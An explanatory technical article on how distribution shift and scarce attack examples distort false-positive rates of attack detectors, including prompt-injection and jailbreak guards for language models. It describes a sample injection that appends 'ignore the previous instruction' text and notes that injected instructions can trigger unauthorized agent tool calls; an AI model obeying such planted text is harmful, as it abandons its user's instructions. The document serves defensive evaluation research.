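# Distribution shift and false-positive rates in attack detectors trained on limited attack examples

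## How attack detectors are scored, and why false alarms dominate when attacks are rare

An attack detector is a program that scores each input or action and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Research on them began around 1980 with software that monitored computer systems for break-ins, and developers now also use them with language models. Every detector misses some attacks and raises false alarms on some harmless traffic. The share of harmless traffic it flags is its false-positive rate (FPR).

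Builders measure the false-positive rate (FPR) on whatever data they have. Later traffic usually differs from that data at least slightly, and researchers call any such difference distribution shift. A rate measured on one body of traffic can be far too low or far too high for another. The size of the error depends largely on the training data, which may include only a few kinds of attack and a narrow sample of harmless traffic. Where attacks are rare, even an error of one percentage point in the FPR matters a great deal.

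### What a detector examines

A detector that monitors a network reads packets, the small units in which computers send data, or flows, which summarize the packets two machines exchange in one connection. A detector that runs on a single computer may instead read audit records, which log what users and programs did on it.

An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a browser or an email program, to carry out a task. Its traffic includes the user's prompts, the text it retrieves from documents and web pages, its tools' outputs and the actions it proposes. A guard is a detector that sits before, inside or after a language model or agent and blocks or flags any of this traffic.

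Many attack detectors look for prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *PromptShield*. An application asks a model to summarize the opening of the Declaration of Independence, but someone has added a sentence at the end telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and output the word "Injected." If the attack works, the application gets back only that word. The application is vulnerable because it joins its own instruction and the outside text into a single string. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that the consequences can go further in an agent, where an injected instruction can carry over from one step to the next and trigger unauthorized tool calls.

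"Benign" here describes traffic without the kind of attack the detector is meant to find, whatever the traffic looks like and whatever else may be wrong with it. Jacob and colleagues count a toxic request as benign if it contains no injection, because a different filter is meant to catch toxic requests.

### Three ways to build a detector

Signature detectors flag whatever matches patterns that their builders defined in advance from known attacks. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), credits this method with finding known attacks quickly, but it has difficulty with new ones, and somebody has to keep the signatures up to date. A pure signature matcher may have no numerical score, in which case the breadth of the signature acts as the threshold. A more general pattern catches more variants of an attack but also flags more harmless traffic. Builders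 can also replace the handwritten patterns with a model trained only on attack examples, but this design still doesn't use benign traffic.

Anomaly detection uses normal behaviour alone to build a statistical picture of what a user, computer or network usually does, then flags departures from it. This can expose new attacks, as well as abuse of legitimate privileges that would be hard to describe in a rule. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and an attacker may be able to gradually train the system to accept hostile activity as normal.

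In supervised classification, a learning algorithm fits a boundary between labelled examples of attacks and of benign traffic. Jacob and colleagues trained their prompt-injection detector this way, on about 20,000 examples, roughly half of them attacks. Such a detector's false alarms depend as much on which benign examples its builders collected as on which attacks they had.

### Counting the errors

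When someone knows the true label of each input, every decision falls into one of four groups. A true positive is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. A false positive is a benign input that it flags, and a true negative is a benign input that it lets through. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
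| Detection rate, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of attacks flagged |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of benign traffic flagged |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of alarms that are real attacks |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

The detection rate is calculated only from attacks and the FPR only from benign traffic, so neither changes merely because attacks become rarer, but precision does. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) shows this with twenty items and a classifier that finds 60% of the positives and wrongly flags 40% of the negatives. With ten positives and ten negatives, its precision and F1 are both 0.6. With five positives, fifteen negatives and the same two rates, precision falls to 0.33 and F1 to 0.43. Accuracy, the share of all decisions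 that are right, is 0.6 in both cases, so it does not reflect these drops.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the detector to miss more attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the FPR at every threshold. The curve runs from the point where the detector flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Random guessing produces the diagonal between those two points.

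The area under the ROC curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

### The base-rate argument

The base rate is the share of traffic that is attacks. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, made it central to the evaluation of intrusion detectors. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance, "contrary to what has previously been thought".

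His 2000 article introduces the point with a medical test. The test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the 99% of sick people who do.

Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given an attack into the probability of an attack given an alarm, makes this exact. Let b be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the FPR. A fraction bD of all traffic consists of attacks that raise an alarm, and a fraction (1 − b)F consists of benign inputs that do. So

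precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

When the base rate b is tiny, 1 − b is nearly 1, so most alarms are real only if the false-positive rate F is less than about bD, where D is the detection rate. The tolerable false-positive rate is therefore no higher than roughly the base rate.

Take a detector that receives 100,000 inputs a day, of which 10 are attacks, and that catches 90% of attacks. It raises 9 real alarms a day. The rest depends on the FPR:

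| FPR | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9 | about 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 9 | about 8% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 9 | about 47% |

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. If the detector caught all ten attacks at an FPR of 1%, precision would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Axelsson considered a small installation with a few tens of workstations, producing a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and an FPR of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that figure only to about 58%. Raising the FPR to 1 in 1,000 lowers the share of real alarms to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Records that raise no alarm are nearly always benign, because so few records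 come from attacks.

Whether low precision makes a detector useless depends on the people who read its alarms. Axelsson knew of no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research into the operators of power stations, mills and ships. He judged that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. The exact tolerance of security staff remains uncertain because this evidence comes from other trades, but a queue where only one alarm in a hundred is real is clearly a problem even without a precise figure.

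He then compared published detectors with his requirement. Several, including all the anomaly detectors, had FPRs between ten and a thousand times too high, while some other systems came close to meeting the requirement. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. An installation under constant attack would have a different base rate, but the same formula would apply.

The rates also depend on what counts as one event. Axelsson, for example, grouped audit records into events of ten. This choice has a large effect for agents. If a guard with an FPR of 1% checks each of 50 tool outputs in one harmless task, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

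The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. If an analyst investigates it, the analyst loses time, and precision describes that burden well. A guard that blocks automatically may have no analyst reviewing its alarms. Shire and Kim note that a blocked input never reaches the model, so a false alarm harms the user whose legitimate request fails. For that user, the FPR matters more directly than precision. Jacob and colleagues doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

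Operators can respond to alarms somewhat better without a better detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for deciding on a response, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. Such policies can make better use of the alarms, but they do not reduce the number of benign inputs that score above the threshold.

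### Why a high F1 or AUC can say so little

Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic does. On a test set that is half attacks and half benign inputs, lowering the FPR from 1% to 0.01% raises the F1 of the detector in the worked case only from about 0.942 to about 0.947. On the example's daily traffic, the same change cuts false alarms from roughly 1,000 to 10. Shire and Kim calculate that the precision of one detector with an F1 above 0.98 would drop from 0.893 when one input in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

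AUC has a different weakness because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. If a detector must run at an FPR of at most 0.01%, the relevant part of the ROC curve covers one ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis. A detector that caught no attacks in that region would lose at most 0.0001 in AUC. AUC can also rank real products differently than their detection rates at a low FPR do. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, Meta's PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.874 and InjecGuard had 0.765, but at an FPR of 1%, PromptGuard caught 12.8% of attacks and InjecGuard caught 20.4%.

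These mistakes are common. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied, at least in part, on performance measures unsuited to the application. They describe a classifier that detects 99% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Its ROC curve looks excellent, but with one attack per hundred benign inputs, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it detects. They recommend reporting precision and recall, and computing the AUC only up to an FPR that users could tolerate.

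A popular alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier favour it for imbalanced data because it shows directly what fraction of alarms are real. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that the area under this curve is a better measure than AUC whenever positives are rare. They prove that correcting any neighbouring pair of wrongly ordered examples raises AUC by the same amount, while the precision-recall area rises more when the pair is near the top of the score range. Which measure is better depends on the classifier's purpose. They agree that evaluation should give more weight to high-scoring mistakes when false positives do more harm than misses, as is the case for some attack detectors. However, the precision-recall area condenses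 many thresholds into one number, and it changes with the proportion of positives in the test set. Random guessing scores 0.5 on a balanced set and about 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive.

For a detector that will run at one threshold, the more useful figure is its detection rate at an FPR its users can tolerate, along with its precision calculated from a realistic base rate. That calculation takes the FPR as given, and Axelsson already had doubts about how such figures were obtained. In an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks between training and test but left the benign background traffic much the same. A detector with too narrow a model of benign traffic would then have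 looked better than it was. He could not check this because export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

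## Which changes in the data alter the false-positive rate

New attacks in the DARPA evaluation could not have raised the false-alarm rate by themselves. If testers change the attacks but keep the same benign traffic, the rate stays the same, however poorly the detector performs on the new attacks.

### Defining the rate for one body of benign traffic

Let s(x) be the score that a detector gives to an input x, and let t be its threshold. Let Q be a distribution of benign traffic, which specifies how often each kind of harmless input turns up. The false-positive rate on Q is

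FPR(Q) = P(s(x) > t), where x comes from Q.

Testers estimate the false-positive rate (FPR) from a sample of Q, the distribution of benign inputs. The FPR does not depend on what the attacks look like or how common they are, so with the detector and threshold fixed, it can change only if Q does.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested released prompt-injection detectors on two groups of attacks hidden in emails and tables. One group inserted scams and misinformation, while the other changed the model's behaviour, for example by making it reply in a cipher. The 86-million-parameter version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 missed 21.7% of the scams and misinformation and 69.3% of the behaviour changes, but its FPR was 14.5% in both tests, which used the same 778 benign documents. Similarly, *Detecting CAN Masquerade Attacks with Signal Clustering Similarity* (2022) reports an FPR of 13.64% for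 a detector on a vehicle's internal network, regardless of the attack.

The attacks used in training matter because they help shape the score. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. One detector, MTK, compares the model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with examples from one attack family, then reset the threshold for a nominal FPR of 5%. When MTK guarded the model Llama-3, its detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. When it guarded Mistral, the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The change appeared in the detection rates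 because the researchers reset the threshold. If they had kept the old one, any change in the benign scores around it would have altered the FPR too.

### Four kinds of change

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes three standard types of distribution shift. In prior probability shift, the proportion of each class changes, but the members of each class look the same. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the correct label for any given input does not. In concept shift, the boundary between the classes moves.

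Covariate shift can affect both classes at once. For example, when Twitter doubled its maximum message length in 2017, both favourable and unfavourable tweets could become longer. For an attack detector, considering the two classes separately is more useful, because a change in benign inputs affects the FPR and a change in attacks affects the detection rate. In the table, the detector and its threshold are assumed to stay fixed.

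| Change | FPR | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign shift: different harmless inputs | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Attack shift: different attacks | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Different base rate, with each class otherwise the same | Same | Same | Changes |
| Different definition of an attack | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The base-rate row follows from the definitions, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) notes. But in real data, the base rate rarely changes alone. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warn that a ROC curve may not hold under a new class balance if the classes contain subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates.

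Suppose a company faces a phishing campaign. Attacks become more common, and so do harmless messages from employees asking about suspicious emails. If the detector flags 11% of those questions and 0.8% of other benign messages, its FPR is 1.0% when the questions make up 2% of benign traffic and 2.8% when they make up 20%. The base rate of attacks also rose, but the change in the mix of benign messages caused the increase in the FPR.

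In *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, Fawcett and Flach (2005) distinguish two general types of domain. They argue that Webb and Ting's objection applies mainly to one type, and that the other includes real domains where the ROC curve should hold. In attack detection, whether the curve holds depends on whether the events that bring more attacks also change what harmless users do.

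Changing the definition of an attack can change the FPR even if the traffic and the detector's decisions stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 100 of 10,000 benign inputs, an FPR of 1%. Those 10,000 inputs include 200 toxic requests, 60 of which the detector flags. If its operator decides to count toxic requests as attacks, 40 false positives remain among 9,800 benign inputs, and the FPR falls to 0.41%. Testers often have to make such decisions. Biswas left out some of the injected instructions in a public dataset, such as requests to recommend a book, because a guard is arguably right to give them a low score.

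### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign traffic and 3 for attacks. With a threshold of 2.33, the detector flags 1% of benign traffic and 75% of attacks.

The operator connects the detector to a new domain, where benign inputs look slightly more like attacks and their scores follow N(1,1). The threshold of 2.33 is now 1.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the FPR rises to 9.2%. The detection rate remains 75%. With 100,000 benign inputs a day, false alarms rise from about 1,000 to about 9,200 a day.

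To restore a 1% FPR, the operator has to raise the threshold to 3.33. That reduces the detection rate to about 37%, because the threshold is now above the average attack score. The benign shift has therefore made the detector worse at any tolerable FPR, and changing the threshold only lets the operator choose between more false alarms and more missed attacks.

If the benign traffic had stayed the same and the attack scores had fallen to N(2,1), the FPR would have remained 1% and the detection rate would have dropped to the same 37%. Operators may see only the number of alarms and cannot tell from it which kind of change has occurred. In this example, an alarm rate of 9.2% could mean that benign scores have moved to N(1,1) and there are no attacks, or that benign traffic is unchanged and attacks now make up about 11% of the total. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*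 (2023) makes the more general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift.

The same shift has a proportionally larger effect on a detector set to a lower FPR. Moving the benign scores from N(0,1) to N(1,1) raises an FPR of 5% about fivefold, to 26%, but raises an FPR of 0.01% about 33-fold, to 0.33%. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a detector of images altered to fool a classifier. The experiment added random noise to harmless images and kept only those whose classification did not change. Weak noise had little effect, but the strongest noise raised a 5% FPR to 17.5% and a 1% FPR to 12.4%. This is a problem for detectors of rare attacks, which need a very low FPR.

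The base rate of attacks in the training data can also change the FPR, although the base rate in the test data does not. Suppose a classifier converts the original scores into probabilities of attack and flags anything above 50%. If half of its training examples are attacks and it has learned the probabilities correctly, its cutoff corresponds to a score of 1.5 and its FPR is 6.7%. With 1% attacks in training, the cutoff rises to about 3.03 and the FPR falls to 0.12%, while the ROC curve stays the same.

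### How far real detectors move

Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one public dataset, so the first column of results is 1% by design. Biswas then kept the same thresholds for other data.

| Detector | FPR on the prompts used to set the threshold | FPR on emails and tables | FPR on benign prompts from a jailbreak dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 1.3% |
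| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 1.0% | 14.5% | 16.6% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 1.0% | 2.7% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model asked to judge each input | 1.0% | 0.1% | 8.8% |

Moving to emails and tables multiplied ProtectAI-v2's FPR by about 40 but cut Qwen's to a tenth of its former value. The size of a benign shift therefore depends on how a particular detector scores the new inputs, and the only reliable way to measure it is to run the detector on them.

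Resetting the threshold can reduce the detection rate as much in practice as in the worked example. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for an FPR of 5% on Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. At this threshold, MTK guarding Llama-2 flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in ToxicChat, which come from real users, and detected an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families. Resetting the threshold using ToxicChat prompts lowered the FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to 5.4%, but the average detection rate fell to 57.0%.

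Raising the threshold loses few detections when attacks remain far from the new benign data. *USAD* (2026) tested two statistics for detecting altered images on a newer collection of clean photographs. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the clean batches, the statistics still detected 99.57% and 99.93% of the altered batches. However, *USAD* classifies whole batches, which is easier than classifying each input separately. In the worked example, if attack scores follow N(6,1), raising the threshold to 3.33 still leaves a detection rate of 99.6%.

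Benign traffic can also stay stable for months. *Unsupervised Detection and Clustering of Malicious TLS Flows* (2021) measured an FPR of 0.031% over one week and 0.032% over 111 days on encrypted traffic from a single research network. This is good evidence that time alone need not raise the FPR, but we can infer little from it about other networks.

### Two limits on the new rate

Bounding the new FPR without retesting the detector would be useful. Let Q be the old benign distribution, Q′ the new one, and A the set of inputs the detector flags. The old FPR is the probability of A under Q, and the new FPR is the probability of A under Q′.

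One bound uses the total variation distance between Q and Q′, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. Since A is one such set,

new FPR ≤ old FPR + total variation distance.

For N(0,1) and N(1,1), this distance is 0.38, so the bound is 39%, compared with a true FPR of 9.2%. The bound is loose because the largest difference occurs for the set of scores above 0.5. A detector with that threshold would go from an FPR of 31% to 69%, but even 31% is too high for practical use.

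At low error rates, the bound is useful only if the two distributions are almost identical. It guarantees that an FPR of 1% will not rise above 2% only if the distance is at most 0.01. At that distance, even the best possible classifier could tell which distribution an input came from only 50.5% of the time, if both were equally common. Emails and chat prompts are so easy to tell apart that their distance is close to 1, so the bound allows almost any FPR.

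The other bound uses the ratio between the two densities, which are the relative frequencies of each input under Q′ and Q. If the new density is never more than B times the old one, adding up the probability over all flagged inputs gives

new FPR ≤ B × old FPR.

This bound works well when the kinds of benign input stay the same and only their proportions change. In the phishing example, the share of employees' questions rose from 2% to 20%, so B is 10 and the FPR cannot exceed 10%. The FPR rose to 2.8%, but it would have reached 10% if all the original false alarms had been on those questions.

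If the new traffic includes a kind of input that never occurred in the old traffic, no finite B exists. None exists in the Gaussian example either, even though every score is possible under both distributions, because the ratio is e^(x − 1/2), where x is the score. This ratio is about 6 at the threshold and 33 at a score of 4, and it grows without limit as the score increases.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a family of bounds that includes this one, which uses the maximum density ratio, as an extreme case. Another bound in the family uses the ratio's average under the new distribution. If that average is d, the new FPR is at most √(d × old FPR). Here d is e, about 2.72, so for a detector with an old FPR of 1% the bound is about 16%. Mansour and colleagues also show that their bounds are nearly as tight as possible.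 For the same detector, some benign distribution with an average ratio no higher than 2.72 would produce an FPR of about 13%.

Even with these bounds, an operator needs new benign data. Estimating how far the traffic has shifted usually requires a sample of the new traffic, and running the detector on that sample would measure the FPR directly.

### What different test designs can show

In the table below, A and B are two sources of data, such as two networks or two collections of prompts.

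| Training attacks | Training benign | Test attacks | Test benign | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | A | Both rates on familiar data |
| A | A | B | A | Detection of attacks from a new source, with no new information about the FPR |
| A | A | A | B | The effect of benign shift on the FPR |
| A | A | B | B | The combined effect of a new source, if the FPR and detection rate are reported separately |
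| B | A | A | A | Whether borrowed attacks can replace scarce local ones, and the resulting FPR on A |
| B | A | B | A | Detection of the borrowed attacks, which may only reflect an ability to tell B from A |
| B | A | B | B | Whether the detector flags everything from B, harmless or not |
| A | None | A | A | How a detector built only from attacks treats benign traffic from A |
| A and B | A and B | A and B | A and B | Both rates on known sources |
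| All except B | All except B | B | B | Both rates on a source wholly absent from training, known as leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing |

Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-evaluation of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list ten designs that vary the origin and type of the attacks but always take the benign traffic from one network. They advise against using benign traffic from one network to train a detector for another, because networks vary so much. They also argue that keeping one benign source ensures that the false-positive rate after deployment will match the rate in testing. This is true only if the detector runs on that same network and the network's benign traffic does not change. The ten designs can test how well a detector handles new attacks, but they can't measure how a change in benign traffic affects its false-positive rate.

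Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, instead trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, which is closer to moving a detector to a new network. They summarized the results with F1, which can be low because of either missed attacks or false alarms. The proportion of attacks also differed between the datasets, which also affects F1.

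### Rates that are too low and rates that are too high

A measured FPR will be too low if the benign test set is unusually easy to classify. This can happen when the attacks and benign examples come from different datasets. The detector may then rely on a source shortcut, a feature that identifies an example's dataset but is irrelevant to whether the example is an attack. Benign test examples from the same dataset as the benign training examples score far below the threshold, but harmless inputs from other sources may not.

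A milder form of the problem affected MTK. Some of its benign reference prompts came from Dolly, as did the prompts used to set its threshold. No prompt was used for both purposes, but Dolly prompts still scored lower than real users' prompts. Across four language models, a threshold set for a 5% FPR produced FPRs of 11.6% to 27.2% on ToxicChat. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold with only 200 prompts, but they calculated that chance would rarely raise the FPR above about 9%. The detector HiddenDetect had the opposite result with Mistral, flagging only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts, but it also caught only 3.7% of attacks.

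The measured FPR can also be too high when the benign test data come from a domain that the detector will never serve. ProtectAI-v2's FPR of 39.7% on emails and tables should seriously concern the developer of an email assistant, who would underestimate the FPR by relying on the 1.0% or 1.3% measured on prompts. For an application that receives only short typed questions, the 39.7% may be irrelevant, and the figures for prompts may be a better guide.

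Overestimating the FPR can lead an operator to raise the threshold unnecessarily, which makes the detector miss more attacks. Suppose the detector in the worked example will serve only the original domain, but its operator tests it on the new one, finds an FPR of 9.2% and raises the threshold to 3.33. In use, the detector's FPR will be about 0.04%, below the 1% the operator was willing to accept, and it will miss 63% of attacks instead of 25%.

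## Training on attacks alone, or on a few kinds of attack

A security team often has attack examples before it has a good sample of harmless traffic. Public collections contain thousands of attacks, while a company's prompts, emails and network flows may be private, or may not exist yet because the product hasn't launched. The team can build a detector from the attacks and choose a threshold that catches as many of them as it likes, but it can't estimate from attacks alone how many harmless inputs the detector will flag.

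### Why attack data cannot fix the false-positive rate

Detectors trained on attacks alone take several forms. A one-class model learns the region where its training examples lie and gives high scores to inputs inside it. Builders usually train it on normal behaviour, but can use attacks instead. A similarity detector stores known attacks and scores a new input by its resemblance to the closest one. It often compares embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Signature detectors also count as attack-only if their builders write the patterns from attacks alone.

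The same argument applies to all of these designs. It has four premises:

1. The attack examples alone determine the score of every input.
2. They also determine the threshold. For example, the builder may choose the score that 95% of the attacks exceed.
3. The builder has no benign data and assumes nothing about what benign traffic looks like.
4. Some harmless inputs score above the threshold and others score below it.

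The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of benign traffic that scores above the detector's threshold. The attack data doesn't restrict this fraction. If some harmless inputs score above the threshold and others score below it, the same detector with the same threshold can have any FPR from 0 to 1, depending on the mix of benign traffic.

In the Gaussian example from the previous section, attack scores follow N(3,1). A builder who wants to catch 95% of attacks sets the threshold at 1.36 without looking at any benign traffic. The FPR is 8.8% if benign scores follow N(0,1) and 36% if they follow N(1,1).

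| Share of attacks caught | Threshold | FPR if benign scores follow N(0,1) | FPR if benign scores follow N(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.72 | 4.3% | 24% |
| 95% | 1.36 | 8.8% | 36% |
| 99% | 0.67 | 25% | 63% |

Collecting more attacks would let the builder place the threshold more accurately, but it wouldn't change the last two columns. Each new signature, or each new stored attack at a fixed similarity threshold, adds inputs to the set that the detector flags and removes none, so the FPR can rise as the collection grows but can't fall.

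The fourth premise has exceptions. A detector that flags only files identical to a known piece of malware has an FPR of practically zero, and its builder can know this without any benign data. But the detector misses every altered copy. Exact matching is more likely to cause false positives on text, because a harmless security lecture can quote a prompt injection word for word.

The third premise is easier to dispute because builders usually know something about benign traffic. An analyst writing a signature avoids strings that are common in ordinary use. A similarity detector may use an embedding model trained on large amounts of ordinary text. This knowledge can greatly lower the FPR if it matches the traffic the detector will receive, but a builder can't check that without benign examples.

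### Substitutes for benign examples

Some methods replace the missing class with a reference distribution, a known distribution that the builder chooses. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) analyses this approach for the more common case of having normal data but no anomalies. It defines an observation as anomalous if its density under the normal data, relative to the reference distribution µ, is no higher than some level ρ. What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on both µ and ρ. Many popular algorithms implicitly use a uniform µ, which gives equal probability to equal volumes of the input space.

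The same mathematics works for a builder who has only attacks. Let h(x) be the density of attacks at x relative to µ, and let the detector flag x when h(x) is greater than ρ. Steinwart and colleagues show that finding this region is equivalent to a classification problem. The builder gives the real examples one label, draws artificial examples from µ and gives them the other, then weights the two classes by 1/(1 + ρ) and ρ/(1 + ρ). With these weights,

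P(attack | x) = h(x) / (h(x) + ρ),

which is above one half exactly when h(x) is above ρ.

This limits how much of the reference distribution the detector can flag. Every flagged input is more than ρ times as common among attacks as it is under µ, so the flagged inputs together make up less than 1/ρ of µ. With ρ = 100, the detector flags less than 1% of the reference distribution.

That figure approximates the real FPR only if µ resembles real benign traffic. In the Gaussian example, a builder who takes µ to be N(0,1) and sets ρ to 12 gets a threshold of about 2.33 and an FPR of 1% on µ. If the real benign scores follow N(1,1), the FPR is 9.2%. A uniform µ would be a particularly bad choice for text. Almost all possible strings are gibberish, so a detector could flag nearly every English sentence and still have an FPR near zero on µ.

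Steinwart and colleagues also allow a µ that the builder does not know but can sample from. A builder who can sample real benign traffic can use its distribution as µ, which makes the method ordinary supervised classification.

Positive-unlabelled learning uses real traffic without requiring anyone to identify its benign examples. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, developed their method for biological databases. A specialist database lists proteins known to have some function, and a general one contains many other proteins, a few of which also have that function. In attack detection, the positive examples are the recognised attacks, and the unlabelled examples are the rest of the recorded traffic, which is mostly benign but includes attacks that nobody noticed.

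Elkan and Noto assume that every attack has the same chance c of being recognised, whatever it looks like. The builder trains a classifier to separate recognised attacks from all other traffic, and its output g(x) estimates the probability that x is a recognised attack. Only real attacks can be in that group, so

g(x) = c × P(attack | x), and therefore P(attack | x) = g(x) / c.

To estimate c, the builder averages g(x) over recognised attacks that were not in the training data. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative examples, Elkan and Noto labelled 20% of the positives. Using 20 labelled validation examples, they estimated c as 0.193, close to the true value of 0.2.

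The assumption is hard to defend for attacks because security teams notice some kinds much more easily than others. Suppose half of all attacks are crude and half are subtle, and no benign input resembles either kind. If the team recognises 40% of the crude attacks and 2% of the subtle ones, the averaging method estimates c as about 0.38. A subtle attack then gets a probability of 0.02/0.38, or about 5%, although it is certainly an attack. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* deals with biased samples like this one. It criticises existing approaches because they either have to estimate each positive example's chance of being labelled or make overly restrictive assumptions about the labelling.

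Elkan and Noto's method can estimate the proportion of attacks in a body of traffic if the recognised attacks and the unlabelled inputs both come from that traffic. When the attacks come from a public collection and the unlabelled inputs from a company's logs, the proportion can't be identified. The classifier can still rank inputs by how likely they are to be attacks, provided the public attacks are representative of those in the logs, but the builder needs other information to turn its scores into probabilities and choose a threshold.

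Testing a detector on unlabelled traffic as if it were all benign also gives the wrong FPR. Suppose 1% of the traffic is attacks, and the detector catches 90% of them and flags 0.1% of benign inputs. The apparent FPR is 1.0%, ten times the true rate, because most of the "false alarms" are real attacks. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct this error, but the correction requires the proportion of attacks in the unlabelled data.

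### Training on benign traffic alone

An anomaly detector trained only on benign traffic has the opposite problem. Its builder can set the FPR by placing the threshold at a high percentile of benign scores, but can't measure the detection rate without attacks.

When the threshold is set on a fresh sample of n benign inputs, the true FPR will typically differ from the target F by about √(F(1 − F)/n). For a target of 5%, that is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 inputs and 0.2 points with 10,000. In simulations in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021), the FPR converged on its 5% target as the number of normal examples used to set the threshold rose from 100 to 10,000.

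The builder can lose this control on a different network or in a different application, however large the original sample was.

A classifier trained on both classes can fail in the same way if its benign examples come from the wrong domain. Biswas tested a detector trained on prompts that users type directly to a model. It flagged essentially all realistic documents from other domains, so its FPR was close to 1, and its AUC for distinguishing documents with injections from those without was only about 0.62. Biswas concluded that the detector had learned to recognise the domain of a text, and stopped using the detector.

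### Adding a few kinds of attack

Many builders have benign data from the right domain but know only a few kinds of attack. They could add those attacks to an anomaly detector's training data. Ye and colleagues tested whether adding known anomalies in this way always helps, using six detectors and three datasets. In each experiment they chose one class as normal, added examples of one anomalous class to the training data, and measured how well the detector found each of the other classes.

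One of their comparisons used two related neural networks. Deep SVDD learns only from normal data. It maps that data close to a central point and scores an input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD works the same way but also learns from labelled anomalies, which it pushes away from the centre. The researchers set both models' thresholds on normal data for the same target FPR, so the effect of the added anomalies appeared in the detection rate.

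With Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, they used tops as the normal class and shirts, which look similar, as the training anomalies. Adding the shirts made the detector much better at finding similar items such as pullovers. For dissimilar items such as boots, the detection rate stayed about the same or fell significantly.

They found larger effects in data on the misuse of cellular radio spectrum. Training on one kind of misuse raised the detection rate for that kind and a closely related one from almost zero to more than 93%, but detection of two other kinds fell by more than 50%.

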